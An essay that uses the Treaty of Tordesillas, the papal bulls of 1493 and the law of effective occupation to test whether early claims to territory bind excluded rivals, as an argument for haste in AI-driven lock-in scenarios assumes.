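# Do early claims to new territory bind rivals? Papal grants, the Treaty of Tordesillas, effective occupation and AI

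## What it means for a claim to bind others

In June 1494 envoys of Castile and Portugal met at Tordesillas and agreed on a line running from pole to pole through the Atlantic. New lands to the east would go to Portugal, and those to the west to Castile. Hardly any European had seen these lands. The people who lived there knew nothing of the agreement, and the other kings of Europe had not signed it. By the middle of the seventeenth century French towns stood on the St Lawrence, English colonies ran from Massachusetts to Barbados, and the Dutch held the Hudson valley, all on Castile's side of the line.

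Historians and lawyers still disagree about what such a division was worth. The question now has a second use. Some people who study advanced AI worry that whichever state or company pulls ahead could settle very large matters, such as who owns the resources of the solar system, before anyone else is ready to take part. From there it is a short way to an argument for haste:

1. We would make some large decisions better later, when we know more.
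2. A rival may decide first.
3. Whatever the rival decides will bind us.
4. So we must decide now.

Step 3 is a general statement about how states treat one another's early decisions, and it can be checked against more than five centuries of claims to new territory.

### The case for deciding first

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, set out the worry behind the argument. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period when AI that does research sharply speeds up technological progress, and they think a century of progress could fit into a few years. New developments would then force "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". To illustrate this, they replay the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.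 Decisions get worse in this scenario because technology accelerates while people and institutions mostly don't. That is a good reason to put off whatever can wait, and the paper recommends leaving some problems until better AI can help with them.

However, the paper also suggests that a country or company with a temporary lead might make it permanent by grabbing resources off Earth before its competitors could get there. Star systems look easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might keep them indefinitely. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established. The paper cites Russia as a precedent. Its territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it still draws strength from that land.

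The Russian case supports a narrower claim than step 3 needs. Russia sent soldiers, traders and tax collectors into Siberia and governed what it took, so its history suggests that a state tends to keep land it occupies. It is very little evidence about land a state has merely claimed. The star systems example has a similar limit, because the settlers in that scenario have arrived and can defend the place.

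It would also be unfair to attribute step 4 to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Mostly they want rules and institutions in place early, and some of the rules they suggest are agreements to wait, such as a ban on sending probes to settle other stars until there is wide approval. They think a clear legal prohibition on exclusive grabs would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could. If so, whether a grab holds depends partly on how everyone else responds. But a government or company might conclude from the same premises that it should race to decide first.

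One of their reasons for acting early does not rely on step 3. Nobody yet knows whether the United States or China will lead in superintelligence, so each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no motive to sign a deal. This argument for bargaining now depends on whether the winner would keep its word.

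A little arithmetic shows how much weight step 3 carries in the case for haste. Let *C* be the cost of deciding now instead of later, *p* the chance that a rival will otherwise decide first, *L* the loss we suffer if the rival's decision binds us, and *b* the chance that early decisions of this kind do bind other parties. Haste pays when

*p* × *b* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is one half and *L* is ten times *C*. If early decisions always bind, the left side is five times *C* and we should hurry. If they bind one time in ten, it is half of *C* and we should wait. The same *b* applies to the rival's claims and to ours, which people in a race can easily forget. If a rival's hasty claim would not hold against us, ours would not hold against the rival, and we would have incurred *C* for nothing.

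The model is crude because it treats all early decisions alike. Some surely bind better than others, and the most interesting question is which ones.

### Three senses of "bind"

People say that a claim "binds" when they mean quite different things, and a claim can bind in one sense while failing in another.

- The signatories keep the bargain. Castile honours Portugal's side of the line and Portugal honours Castile's.
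- Excluded powers stay out. An excluded power is a state with an interest in the territory that was not party to the grant or treaty dividing it, as France was in 1494.
- Later treaties or courts treat the claim as valid when they come to decide who owns the place.

Two crowns could respect a line between themselves for generations while other powers crossed it freely. Centuries later, a state could cite a claim that rivals had ignored at the time as evidence before a tribunal, and might even win.

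The argument for haste works only if early claims keep excluded powers out. In that argument, "we" are an excluded power, because it supposes that the rival has decided without us. Whether signatories keep their agreement matters a great deal to anyone considering a deal, but hardly at all to those outside it. Whether later law treats a claim as valid also matters to outsiders, but its effects are slow and occur only where courts or treaties can constrain the parties.

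A state may stay out of a territory because it has no ships or no interest in going, so its absence is evidence that a claim bound it only if it had both the means and the motive to enter. Even then, it may have stayed away because it feared the claimant's navy rather than because it accepted the claim. In discussions of AI, the extreme case of such superior force is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. An actor with that much power could take what it liked with or without an earlier claim, and rivals' hurried counterclaims would not stop it. So this possibility, though alarming, gives rivals little reason to rush out claims of their own.

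Premature claims matter most for the argument. A claim is premature if the claimant makes it before it knows, holds or can defend what it claims. The division of 1494 was premature on all three counts, because neither crown knew what lay along most of the line, and neither governed it or could have guarded it. Many premature claims are also paper claims, which rest on a document, proclamation or filing with little or no presence behind them. But a claim can be premature even with some presence behind it, as when a state claims the whole interior of an unexplored continent because it has a small garrison on the coast.

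### How lawyers sort claims to land

International lawyers have terms for the stages between seeing a place and owning it. Most of these terms acquired their modern meanings long after 1494, in disputes over islands and frontiers.

*Terra nullius* is land that the law treats as belonging to no state and so open to occupation, such as an empty volcanic island that no state governs. Europeans often treated inhabited land as vacant when it suited them. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, however, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, found that states in the colonial period had not regarded territory as *terra nullius* if its peoples had a social and political organisation. *Territory*, a chapter from a textbook of international law, notes that this finding contradicted some writers of the period. *Territory* also separates *terra nullius*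 from *res communis*, which includes the high seas and outer space. Everyone may use these areas, and states generally cannot bring them under their sovereignty. Essentially no ordinary land is still *terra nullius*, according to Kohen and Hébié (2021), in *Territory, Acquisition*, an entry in the Max Planck encyclopedia of public international law.

*Discovery* means finding out that a piece of land exists. Suppose a captain sights the empty island, rows ashore, raises a flag, reads out a proclamation and sails home. Lawyers have never thought the sighting alone enough to give ownership, except perhaps in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and that exception is disputed. Claimants usually added a ceremony like the captain's.

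On the modern view, this gives the captain's king an *inchoate title*, an incomplete right that lapses unless occupation follows within a reasonable time. No fixed number of years counts as reasonable. The title puts other states on notice that somebody has a prior interest. If the king sends nobody for a century and another state starts to run the island, the king loses his right to it. The Swiss jurist Max Huber put the doctrine in roughly this form in 1928, when he arbitrated between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas.

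*Effective occupation* is the actual, continuing exercise of authority over a place, as opposed to having found or claimed it. Small acts of administration can be enough. In 2002 the International Court awarded two small islands, Ligitan and Sipadan, to Malaysia over Indonesia. According to Kohen and Hébié, the judges were persuaded by a bird reserve and official rules on collecting turtle eggs. Such acts count because a government performs them in its official capacity. Egg collecting by private fishermen over the same period would not have counted by itself. A company can establish a state's title only if the state has given it public powers, as the Dutch state did with its East India Company.

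How much state activity a court requires depends on the place and on the strength of rival claims. Title in international law is usually relative, so a state with little evidence of administration can win if its rival has even less.

*Recognition* is another state's acceptance of a claim as valid, by treaty, statement or conduct. Its importance is clearest when states refuse it. After Iraq declared that it had annexed Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council unanimously held the annexation void and called on all states not to recognise it. The claim had no legal standing even though Iraqi troops controlled the country.

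*Acquiescence* is silence in the face of a claim where a protest would be expected, which courts later treat as acceptance. The standard example is the temple of Preah Vihear, on the Thai-Cambodian border. Under a 1904 treaty, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which ruled Cambodia, had their frontier surveyed, and the French authorities produced a map that put the temple in Cambodia. The Siamese government accepted the map and asked for more copies, and a Siamese prince afterwards attended an official reception at the temple under a French flag. When Thailand contested the site decades later, the International Court held in 1962 that Thailand had already accepted the frontier. Courts do not readily find acquiescence. Kohen and Hébié require that the silent state knew or should have known of the other's acts, and that the situation called for a reply.

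By contrast, when the Rio Grande shifted its course and the United States claimed the ground between the old bed and the new one, Mexico never stopped objecting. The United States argued, in part, that it had held the ground peacefully and without interruption. Arbitrators rejected that argument in 1911, largely because of Mexico's objections.

This is fairly good news for a state that fears a rival's early claim. A claim on paper gains force against an outsider mainly if the outsider does not object, and objecting is much easier than staking a claim of one's own. However, some writers think that diplomatic notes are not enough in a serious dispute, and that the objecting state should go further, for instance by proposing arbitration. More importantly, protest works best for a state that already has some title to protect. If the land really is *terra nullius* and a rival moves in and governs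 it, *Territory* treats the consent of other states only as useful evidence, so their objections alone may not prevent the rival from acquiring it.

### States that did not sign

Two states that divide a territory by treaty have a stronger claim against each other than a state acting alone would have, but the treaty generally gives them no claim against other states. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the law on how states make and interpret treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent (United Nations, 1980). Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and that state expressly accepts it in writing. According to the scholarly commentary *Article 34*, the rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states, and it is not absolute.

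One exception to the rule that treaties bind only their parties could matter a good deal for treaties that divide land. *Territory* describes boundary treaties as a special kind that sets up a regime valid against all states, including those that never signed, because borders need to be stable. If France and Spain settle their frontier, Germany must respect the line too. The exception probably does not let two powers divide an unexplored region to which neither has title and hold other states to the result. Neighbours fixing a frontier are dealing with land that is already theirs, whereas these two powers would have no territory to delimit. As Huber held in the Palmas case, Spain could not transfer more rights than it possessed.

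A treaty's rules can also bind outsiders through custom, as Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows, when states in general come to follow those rules as law. An early division of territory would need widespread acceptance to become binding in this way, and the excluded powers can withhold theirs.

The Convention entered into force in January 1980 and covers only treaties made after that date, so it cannot by itself settle what the line of 1494 meant for France or England. The principle is older, and Huber relied on it in 1928 when he found that Spain's treaties with other powers could not bind the Netherlands. But tribunals judge the creation of a right by the law of its own time, and ask only whether the right has since kept up with changes in the law. By that standard the Iberian crowns had a better case than Article 34 would suggest. Kohen and Hébié list the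 decisions of popes and international conferences among the acts that could once confer title to territory, and Castile had obtained its papal grants the year before its treaty with Portugal.

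## The papal grants and the Treaty of Tordesillas, 1493 to 1750

Portugal had been receiving papal grants of its own for decades. In the 1440s its ships began to bring home slaves and gold dust from the African coast beyond Cape Bojador, in what is now Western Sahara. Castile claimed the same coast as an inheritance from the Visigothic kings who had once ruled Spain. In April 1454 the Castilian government complained that a Portuguese captain had seized a ship returning from Guinea, as Europeans called West Africa, and it threatened war. Nine months later Pope Nicholas V ruled in Portugal's favour. His bull, a formal papal letter, reserved trade and conquest south of Bojador to Portugal and threatened other Catholics who went there with excommunication.

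*European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States* (Davenport, 1917) prints the main bulls and treaties with a history of each. From these documents we can roughly compare the effect of a pope's grant on Castile with the effect of Castile's own promise.

The grant did little to deter Castile, which went on claiming Guinea. When Castile and Portugal went to war over the Castilian succession in 1475, Castilian ships traded there vigorously. The threat of excommunication carried some weight, however, since Ferdinand and Isabella, the new rulers of Castile, told their ambassadors in Rome to get them a licence to trade for Guinea gold without being excommunicated.

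The promise came in the Treaty of Alcáçovas, which ended the war in 1479. Castile agreed to leave Portugal undisturbed in Guinea, Madeira, the Azores, the Cape Verde Islands and any other islands found "from the Canary Islands down toward Guinea". Portugal gave up the Canaries. Whichever side broke the treaty would owe 300,000 gold *doblas*. The following April the Portuguese king ordered his captains to capture foreign ships inside the limits and throw their crews into the sea.

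Castile seems to have kept its word. When Ferdinand and Isabella sent Columbus out in 1492, they forbade him to visit the Portuguese trading post on the Gold Coast or any other port in Guinea. Castilian merchants had the ships and the motive to go there, so the ban looks like real restraint, though fear of the Portuguese captains probably explains some of it.

### The bulls of 1493

A storm drove Columbus into the Tagus on his way home, and in March 1493 John II of Portugal told him that the new lands were Portuguese under the treaty of 1479. The argument had some merit. If the treaty's phrase "down toward Guinea" meant everything south of the Canaries, it covered all that Columbus had found, because the Canaries lie near 28°N and Cuba and Hispaniola near 20°N. John's envoy later proposed giving Portugal the seas south of the Canaries. Ferdinand and Isabella thought the clause covered only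 the approaches to Africa. John began to fit out a fleet to take possession of the lands.

Ferdinand and Isabella turned to the pope, Alexander VI. According to EBSCO's reference article *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Alexander was a Valencian by birth and relied on Ferdinand's armies to protect the papal states from the French. Within the year he had issued four bulls in Castile's favour. The most important, *Inter caetera*, is dated 4 May, although his officials sent it out only in June.

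In *The Papal bull Inter Caetera*, Alexander VI drew a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues west of "any of the islands commonly known as the Azores and Cape Verde". He gave all islands and mainlands "found and to be found" beyond it to the rulers of Castile and their heirs forever. He had heard that many people lived there peacefully, and he granted lordship over them along with the land, on condition that Castile sent suitable men to convert them. No one of any rank, "even imperial and royal", could go there for trade or any other reason without Castile's permission. Anyone who did would be excommunicated immediately, without a judge's ruling.

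Alexander claimed God's authority to dispose of half the Atlantic, but he made one exception, for lands that a Christian king or prince actually possessed at Christmas 1492.

Alexander went further in September, in the bull *Dudum siquidem*, after Ferdinand and Isabella had gone back to Rome during their negotiations with Portugal. He extended their grant to any lands they reached by sailing west or south, even if these turned out to belong to India. He also cancelled earlier papal grants to other rulers wherever those rulers had not taken "actual and real possession", and he specified that a chance visit by their ships did not count. This is close to the distinction Huber drew in 1928 between discovery and occupation. The bull ended, after 38 years, the rights that a pope had granted Portugal for ever in 1455, except where Portugal had already taken possession. Leo X renewed those rights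 in 1514.

John II of Portugal, the first ruler with a serious interest in the question, did not accept the line set by the papal bulls of 1493. In the twentieth century, Argentina and Chile cited the bulls in support of their claims in Antarctica.

### What the two crowns agreed

John complained that a line only 100 leagues out left too little room for the ships constantly sailing to his Atlantic islands. He asked for one halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries. Historians still dispute his motives. Davenport mentions a suggestion that Portugal wanted islands in the north-west Atlantic that appeared on maps but did not exist. The chronicler Las Casas thought John expected to find land to the south-west.

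Ferdinand and Isabella gave way, and the two sides signed at Tordesillas on 7 June 1494. The English text in Teaching Legal History's *Treaty of Tordesillas* has four numbered clauses, followed by oaths.

1. The line runs 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Whatever each crown has found or will find on its own side, Portugal to the east and Castile to the west, belongs to it for ever.
2. Neither side will send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If its ships come upon land there anyway, it will hand the land over immediately.
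3. Within ten months each side will send one or two caravels to meet at Grand Canary, with equal numbers of pilots, astrologers and sailors, some of them travelling on the other side's ships. Together they will sail to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west for 370 leagues, and sign a record of where the line falls. If it crosses land, the parties will build a row of towers or other marks along it.
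4. Castilian ships may cross Portugal's seas freely to reach their own side, provided they go by the direct route. As Columbus was then away on his second voyage, the parties also agreed on a rule for anything Castilian ships found up to 20 June. Land within the first 250 leagues would go to Portugal, and land in the remaining 120 to Castile.

The negotiators then swore that their rulers would not ask the pope to release them from the treaty, or use a release if he gave one unasked. The treaty of 1479 had contained the same vow, and after *Dudum siquidem* John had an obvious reason to want it again. A king could still break both the treaty and this promise, but he could no longer claim a papal dispensation as an excuse. The two sides did ask the pope to confirm the treaty and to censure anyone who violated it. Julius II confirmed it in 1506, twelve years after the two crowns had moved Alexander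 VI's line without papal permission.

The ban on voyages in the treaty's second clause applies only to the ships of Castile and Portugal. For other Europeans, the prohibition rested on the papal bulls, and the French, English and Dutch all came to disregard it.

### Where the line fell

The joint voyage never took place, and the two crowns did not carry out the new arrangements they made in May 1495 either. They had therefore agreed on a distance, but not on the length of a league or the island to measure from. The Cape Verde group spans nearly three degrees of longitude, and Davenport reports that Portugal changed its choice of starting island to suit its interests at the time.

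The treaty's suggestions for measuring the distance were not much help. The pilots could count "degrees of the sun or of north latitude", but a ship sailing due west stays at the same latitude. They could instead add up each day's run in leagues, but they had to guess the ship's speed. Nobody could measure longitude reliably at sea until the eighteenth century.

With modern values for the size of the Earth, it is possible to see how much depended on the choices the treaty left open. The geographer Konrad Kretschmer, whom Davenport cites, took a league to be four Roman miles of about 1,480 metres, which comes to 5.92 km. Iberian pilots of the sixteenth century often counted 17½ leagues to a degree instead. A degree along the equator is about 111.3 km, so this makes a league of 6.36 km. The two distances are then:

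370 × 5.92 km ≈ 2,190 km

370 × 6.36 km ≈ 2,353 km

The length of a degree of longitude is proportional to the cosine of the latitude. At 17°N, roughly the latitude of the islands, one degree is 111.3 × cos 17° ≈ 106.5 km, so the shorter distance covers about 20.6 degrees and the longer one about 22.1.

| Starting island | League of 5.92 km | League of 6.36 km |
|---|---|---|
| Santo Antão, the westernmost (25.4°W) | 46.0°W | 47.5°W |
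| Boa Vista, the easternmost (22.7°W) | 43.2°W | 44.7°W |

The results differ by up to 4.3 degrees, or about 450 km. The easternmost line runs through Rio de Janeiro. São Paulo, at 46.6°W, is on the Portuguese side of only one of the four lines. Some published estimates lie at or beyond the western end of this range. Levesque's *History of Micronesia* puts the line at about 47°W, and the encyclopedia article *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)* puts it between 48° and 49°W.

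The pope's line had a more serious problem. Measured from Santo Antão with the shorter league, 100 leagues is 5.6 degrees, which puts the line at 31°W. But the westernmost of the Azores are at about 31°W, so the line cannot also be 100 leagues west of them.

On any of these measures, the treaty gave Portugal a claim to part of South America. The mainland reaches no further east than about 35°W, so the pope's line, at 31°W, missed it completely. John's extra 270 leagues moved the line 15 or 16 degrees west, which put a long stretch of the coast of Brazil on the Portuguese side. In 1500, six years after the treaty, a Portuguese fleet under Pedro Álvares Cabral landed there.

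### The other side of the globe

Neither crown had said in 1494 where west ended and east began. In 1512 the Portuguese, sailing east, reached the Moluccas, the Spice Islands of present-day Indonesia, which were then the source of the world's cloves. Magellan's Spanish expedition reached them from the other direction in 1521. Leo X's bull of 1514 should have settled the matter for Portugal, since it allowed the Portuguese to keep whatever they found by sailing east, even more than halfway round the world. But both governments ignored the bull and assumed that the line of 1494 continued round the globe, so the question was which side of the opposite meridian the Moluccas were on.

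In 1524 delegations from both sides met at Badajoz and Elvas, neighbouring towns on opposite sides of the border, and reached no decision. To place the opposite meridian, they needed the position of the Atlantic line, which nobody had fixed, and the width of the Pacific, which Europeans had crossed only once. Portugal's own interests also conflicted, because every degree it pushed the line west in Brazil moved the opposite meridian a degree west in Asia, towards the Moluccas.

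The Treaty of Zaragoza ended the dispute over the Moluccas in 1529. Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, pledged his rights there to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, against the wishes of the Castilian parliament. The pledge covered all lands and seas as far as a meridian 17 degrees east of the islands.

On modern maps the Moluccas are near 127°E. The estimates of the Atlantic line given above put its opposite meridian between 131° and 137°E, so Portugal paid for islands that were already on its side. Levesque notes that the Spanish believed the opposite, and Portugal could not prove them wrong. Spain's claim was worth a good deal of money even though it was mistaken, because both countries accepted the division.

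The Philippines lie west of both the meridian opposite the Tordesillas line and the line of 1529, so they belonged to Portugal under both treaties. But Portugal had never occupied them, and Spain began to settle them in 1565 and kept them.

### How well the two sides kept to it

Spain and Portugal respected the division at sea fairly well, although nobody could locate the line. Through most of the sixteenth century, Spain left the route round Africa to Portugal, and Portugal left the Caribbean, Mexico and Peru to Spain. Spain had ships and wanted spices, but it looked for a western route to them instead of using the known route round Africa. When the two countries came into conflict over the Moluccas, their governments held a conference and agreed a price for Spain's claim.

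Some of this would have happened without the treaty. Spain was busy in America from the 1520s, and Portugal was a small country with a great deal of coast to guard. They also had a common enemy in France, and in 1552, as war loomed between France and Charles V, they agreed to protect their fleets. Portugal's good faith also had limits. In 1536 it kept to its side of the line but let French raiders use its harbours, including those in the Azores, to attack Spanish treasure fleets, apparently in the hope that they would leave its own ships alone.

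Still, Castile's conduct before and after 1479 suggests that its own promise counted for more than a pope's prohibition. Castile needed passage through Portuguese waters to reach America, and Portugal needed Castile to stay away from the African trade. Neither was strong enough to do without the other's cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for striking a bargain before anyone knows who will win, but the winner they have in mind might no longer need the loser at all, a situation the Iberian crowns never faced.

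Carlos Madrid, in *Treaty of Tordesillas*, estimates that the treaty was in effect for almost 300 years, apart from 1580 to 1640, when one king ruled both Spain and Portugal. This is about right for the legal texts, but it greatly overstates how long the treaty held in practice in South America.

### Brazil and the Treaty of Madrid

Under the union of the crowns, a Portuguese settler who crossed west of the line was still on his own king's land. Slave raiders from São Paulo pushed far into the interior, and soldiers and missionaries went up the Amazon. The expansion continued after Portugal broke away in 1640. In 1680 Portugal founded Colônia do Sacramento on the River Plate, opposite Buenos Aires, nearly nine degrees west of the most westerly estimate of the line given above. Forty years later Portuguese subjects were mining gold at Cuiabá, almost as far west.

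Spain attacked Colônia repeatedly and recaptured it more than once, but returned it by treaty. In the far interior, Spain had few of its own people to resist the Portuguese, who stayed there.

The treaty that gave Portugal the coast also made its presence inland illegal. Furtado (2021) traces the solution to the diplomat Luís da Cunha. In 1736 and 1737, with the Spanish besieging Colônia and the French landing on the island of Fernando de Noronha, he concluded that Portugal needed a different legal basis for its frontiers. He chose *uti possidetis*, the rule that each side keeps what it holds, which favoured Portugal because it had advanced inland.

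That rule guided the negotiations for the Treaty of Madrid, signed in January 1750. Giannattasio, in *Treaty of Madrid of 1750 and Court society*, notes that historians usually credit the outcome to the skill of Alexandre de Gusmão, a Portuguese official born in Brazil. Ferreira describes distortions in the Portuguese *Mapa das Cortes* of 1749 and argues that the map helped Portugal towards its main aim, Spanish recognition of the land it had occupied in the interior. On the usual account, the distortions made the Portuguese advance look smaller than it was.

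In 1750 the two crowns dropped the line of 1494 and divided South America mostly according to what each held, with exchanges where that suited them. In the largest exchange, according to the encyclopedia article *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)*, Portugal gave up Colônia and its free navigation of the River Plate. In return it received two areas on the Brazilian border and a promise to move seven Jesuit missions, with their 30,000 Guaraní inhabitants, out of one of those areas. The Guaraní possessed that land in any ordinary sense, but the rule of possession applied only between the crowns. Some Guaraní fought and were defeated in 1756.

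The new settlement was also fragile. Commissioners had great trouble marking a frontier through country that few Europeans had mapped, and in 1761 Spain and Portugal cancelled the treaty. This formally restored the old agreements, but Spain did not recover the interior. In 1777 the Treaty of San Ildefonso left most of it with Portugal.

Modern Brazil stretches from about 35°W to 74°W. A Tordesillas line between 46° and 47.5°W gave Portugal a little under a third of that width, and Portugal got the rest by sending people there and having Spain recognise the result afterwards. In the eastern third, the treaty kept away Spain, the rival with the best claim and the most ships in American waters. That was a considerable advantage for a small kingdom that had barely begun to settle the coast. The treaty did not keep out the French, who were trading regularly with Brazil before 1515, or the Dutch,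 who seized much of the north-east in the seventeenth century, and Portugal had to drive both out by force.

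## How France, England and the Dutch treated the line, 1496 to 1790

England was the first excluded power to send ships across the Atlantic. On 5 March 1496, less than two years after Tordesillas, Henry VII licensed the Venetian navigator John Cabot to look for lands "which before this time were unknown to all Christians". Under the text printed in the University of Bristol's *First Letters Patent granted by Henry VII to John Cabot* (2004), Cabot and his sons could "conquer, occupy and possess" whatever they found and were able to hold, as the king's vassals, and no other English subject could go there without their permission. Cabot paid all the costs and owed the king a fifth of the profits. Like the pope in 1493, Henry granted a monopoly over places that nobody in Europe had seen.

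Henry took some care not to offend Spain and Portugal. His patent covers voyages east, west and north but not south, and Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador takes its phrase about unknown lands to mean that Cabot could not intrude on Spanish and Portuguese discoveries. That protected only the lands the two crowns had already found, but the pope had given Castile everything beyond his line. Ferdinand and Isabella saw the difference, and within weeks they wrote to their ambassador in London that such a voyage could not go ahead without harming them or Portugal.

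Cabot crossed the Atlantic in 1497 and, according to The National Archives' *John Cabot*, reached Newfoundland and claimed it for the English crown, though historians disagree about exactly where he landed. The whole island lies west of 52°W, so it is on Castile's side of the line under every estimate given earlier. In 1498 a Spanish envoy told Henry VII that the land belonged to Spain, and reported home that the king would not accept the claim.

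In 1502 Henry licensed a second group of explorers, and this time he barred them only from lands that friendly rulers had found and now possessed. That left nearly all of America open. Hardly anyone in England used this freedom for the next sixty years, so we can learn little from this period about whether the line deterred the English.

### Verrazzano, Cartier and a helpful pope

In 1524 Francis I of France sent the Florentine Giovanni da Verrazzano to look for a northern route to China, and he explored the coast between the Carolinas and Newfoundland. Texas A&M International University counts this as the first official French voyage of exploration. Five years later Verrazzano's brother drew a map that labeled the region *Nova Gallia*, or New France.

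Spain ignored that claim just as France ignored Spain's. *Jacques Cartier (1534-1542)*, a page from the French national library (BnF), describes how Spanish expeditions entered the area in 1525 and 1526 and one founded San Miguel de Gualdape, a short-lived colony on supposedly French land north of Florida.

Francis, a Catholic king, preferred not to defy the papacy openly. In 1532, according to the BnF, Pope Clement VII limited the division to lands that explorers had already discovered. Other accounts date this to 1533, when Clement went to Marseille for the wedding of his relative Catherine de' Medici to one of Francis's sons. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bull of 1493, which also covered lands not yet found. But Clement had reasons to favour France, since Charles V's troops had sacked Rome in 1527 and Clement now had a family tie to Francis. The ruling was probably an informal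 assurance, as no bull containing it seems to survive. Spain had now seen a pope undo an earlier pope's grant, as Portugal had in 1493.

Jacques Cartier sailed for the Gulf of St Lawrence in 1534. At Gaspé he put up a thirty-foot cross with the French royal arms on it. Donnacona, the leader of the Iroquoian town of Stadacona, came out by canoe to object, and Cartier told him that the cross was only a landmark for ships. On a second voyage in 1535, Cartier went up the St Lawrence River as far as the site of Montreal. In August 1541 he founded a settlement near Stadacona, and the following year the colony's commander, the nobleman Roberval, tried again in the same place. By September 1543 all the French had gone home.

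Spain had the ships to destroy this colony and talked about doing so. Charles V's councillors also sounded out Portugal, which thought that Frenchmen could do little harm so far north. Scurvy, cold and the hostility of the Stadaconans defeated the colony without Spanish intervention. The minerals Cartier had taken for diamonds and gold turned out to be worthless.

### Adam's will

Francis's best-known contribution to the dispute is a joke he supposedly made to the Spanish, that the sun shone for him as it did for others and he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that cut him out of his share of the world.

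BnF dates the remark to January 1541 and has Francis making it "half-jokingly" to the Grand Commander of Alcántara, a Spanish knightly order. In its version, the king asked to see "him" in order "to learn how he had divided the world". The commander had not divided anything, so "him" presumably means Adam, and the king probably wanted to see Adam's will. Historians usually cite a letter that the cardinal of Toledo sent to Charles V later that month. On that account, the earliest record is a Spanish official's second-hand summary, in Spanish, of what the king said. The polished French sentence in modern books must be a translation back into French, and the word "clause" may be a later embellishment.

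The Spanish soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo tells a different version in his history of the conquest of Mexico, written decades after the events and first published in 1632. He places the remark in the early 1520s, after a French corsair had captured treasure that Cortés was sending home. In his version, Francis asks Charles V to produce the will in which Adam made the kings of Spain and Portugal his only heirs, and concludes that he may lawfully take whatever he can at sea. Díaz was in Mexico at the time, so this is hearsay. BnF's account mixes the two dates, placing the remark in 1541 but then describing how the king sent out Verrazzano in 1524 without waiting for an answer.

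Francis very likely said something of the kind in the winter of 1540 to 1541, because Spanish diplomats were then pressing him to call off Roberval's expedition. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, he signed Roberval's commission on 15 January 1541. The diplomats' reports from that winter also record his more serious argument that popes had spiritual authority but no power to distribute land among kings, and that sailing past a place and seeing it did not amount to possessing it.

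### Vitoria's lecture at Salamanca

A Spaniard had recently made a more thorough attack on the papal grant. Early in 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who held the senior chair of theology at Salamanca, lectured on Spain's right to rule the peoples of America. The lecture, *De Indis* ("On the Indians"), goes through the titles Spaniards usually relied on and rejects them.

Vitoria argued first that the people of the Indies had governed themselves and held property before the Spanish arrived, and that neither unbelief nor sin took away their rights. The pope could not transfer what was theirs, because he was not the temporal ruler of the world. He had power over worldly matters only as far as spiritual ends required, and none over unbelievers. Their refusal to acknowledge him did not justify war. Discovery gave Spain no title either, because it applied only to things without an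 owner. Vitoria observed that it justified Spanish rule over the people of the Indies no more than it would have justified their rule over Spain if they had discovered it.

Spain's rivals later cited Vitoria enthusiastically, but he took Spain's side on the question that mattered most to them, whether the pope could keep them out of the Indies. He thought the pope could not give away Mexico, but could reserve the work of conversion to the Spanish and forbid other Christians, including the French, to preach or even trade in the Indies if competition would hinder the mission. He thought this was fair, too, since Spain had paid for the voyages. Vitoria also allowed Spain some grounds for war, such as violent resistance to peaceful travellers or the need to protect innocent people from human sacrifice.

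In November 1539 Charles V responded at first by ordering the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from debating the subject and to collect whatever they had written on it. Spanish jurists later gave fuller replies. Juan de Solórzano Pereira, a former judge in Lima, argued in *De Indiarum Iure* (1629) that Christ had held power over the whole world and that popes exercised it on his behalf, so a pope could place unbelievers under a Christian king to have them converted. He added that Spain's long possession had strengthened its title.

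The two sides disagreed about how far papal power reached, and neither could prove its case to the other. A simpler question for an excluded power was whether it obeyed the pope at all. England broke with Rome in 1534 and again under Elizabeth I in 1559.

### Florida and the fighting beyond the line

When France and Spain made peace at Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559, the Spanish negotiators based their claim on the papal bulls and on Spain having paid for the discoveries. The French offered either to keep away from places that Spain and Portugal actually held, or to leave the Indies out of the treaty and let any Frenchman caught there take the consequences. Philip II of Spain rejected the first offer because it implied that the rest of America was open.

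The treaty therefore left out the Indies. By the usual account, the negotiators agreed orally that west of a meridian near the Canaries and south of the Tropic of Cancer, each side could use force without breaking the peace in Europe. Some historians doubt that they named such an exact boundary in 1559. But the practice became common, and the English later called it "no peace beyond the line". In 1634 Louis XIII of France forbade his subjects to attack Spanish and Portuguese ships on the European side of the line, but allowed attacks beyond it until Spain let the French trade there freely.

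Fighting beyond the line suited both sides in the short run. Spain could hang foreign traders as pirates, and foreigners could rob Spanish ships, without either side's government having to go to war or give up its legal position.

Spain used this freedom most brutally in Florida. French Protestants built a fort on the coast of present-day South Carolina in 1562 and soon abandoned it. Two years later a larger party founded Fort Caroline, near modern Jacksonville. The fort threatened Spain's treasure fleets, which sailed home along that coast, so Philip sent Pedro Menéndez de Avilés to remove the French. In September 1565 Menéndez founded St Augustine, about forty miles to the south, and marched some 500 men overland through a storm while most of the French soldiers were away at sea. They took Fort Caroline at dawn and killed more than 130 people, sparing women and children. The same storm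 had wrecked the French ships. Menéndez found the survivors on the beaches in two groups, accepted their surrender and had most of them killed, including their commander, Jean Ribault.

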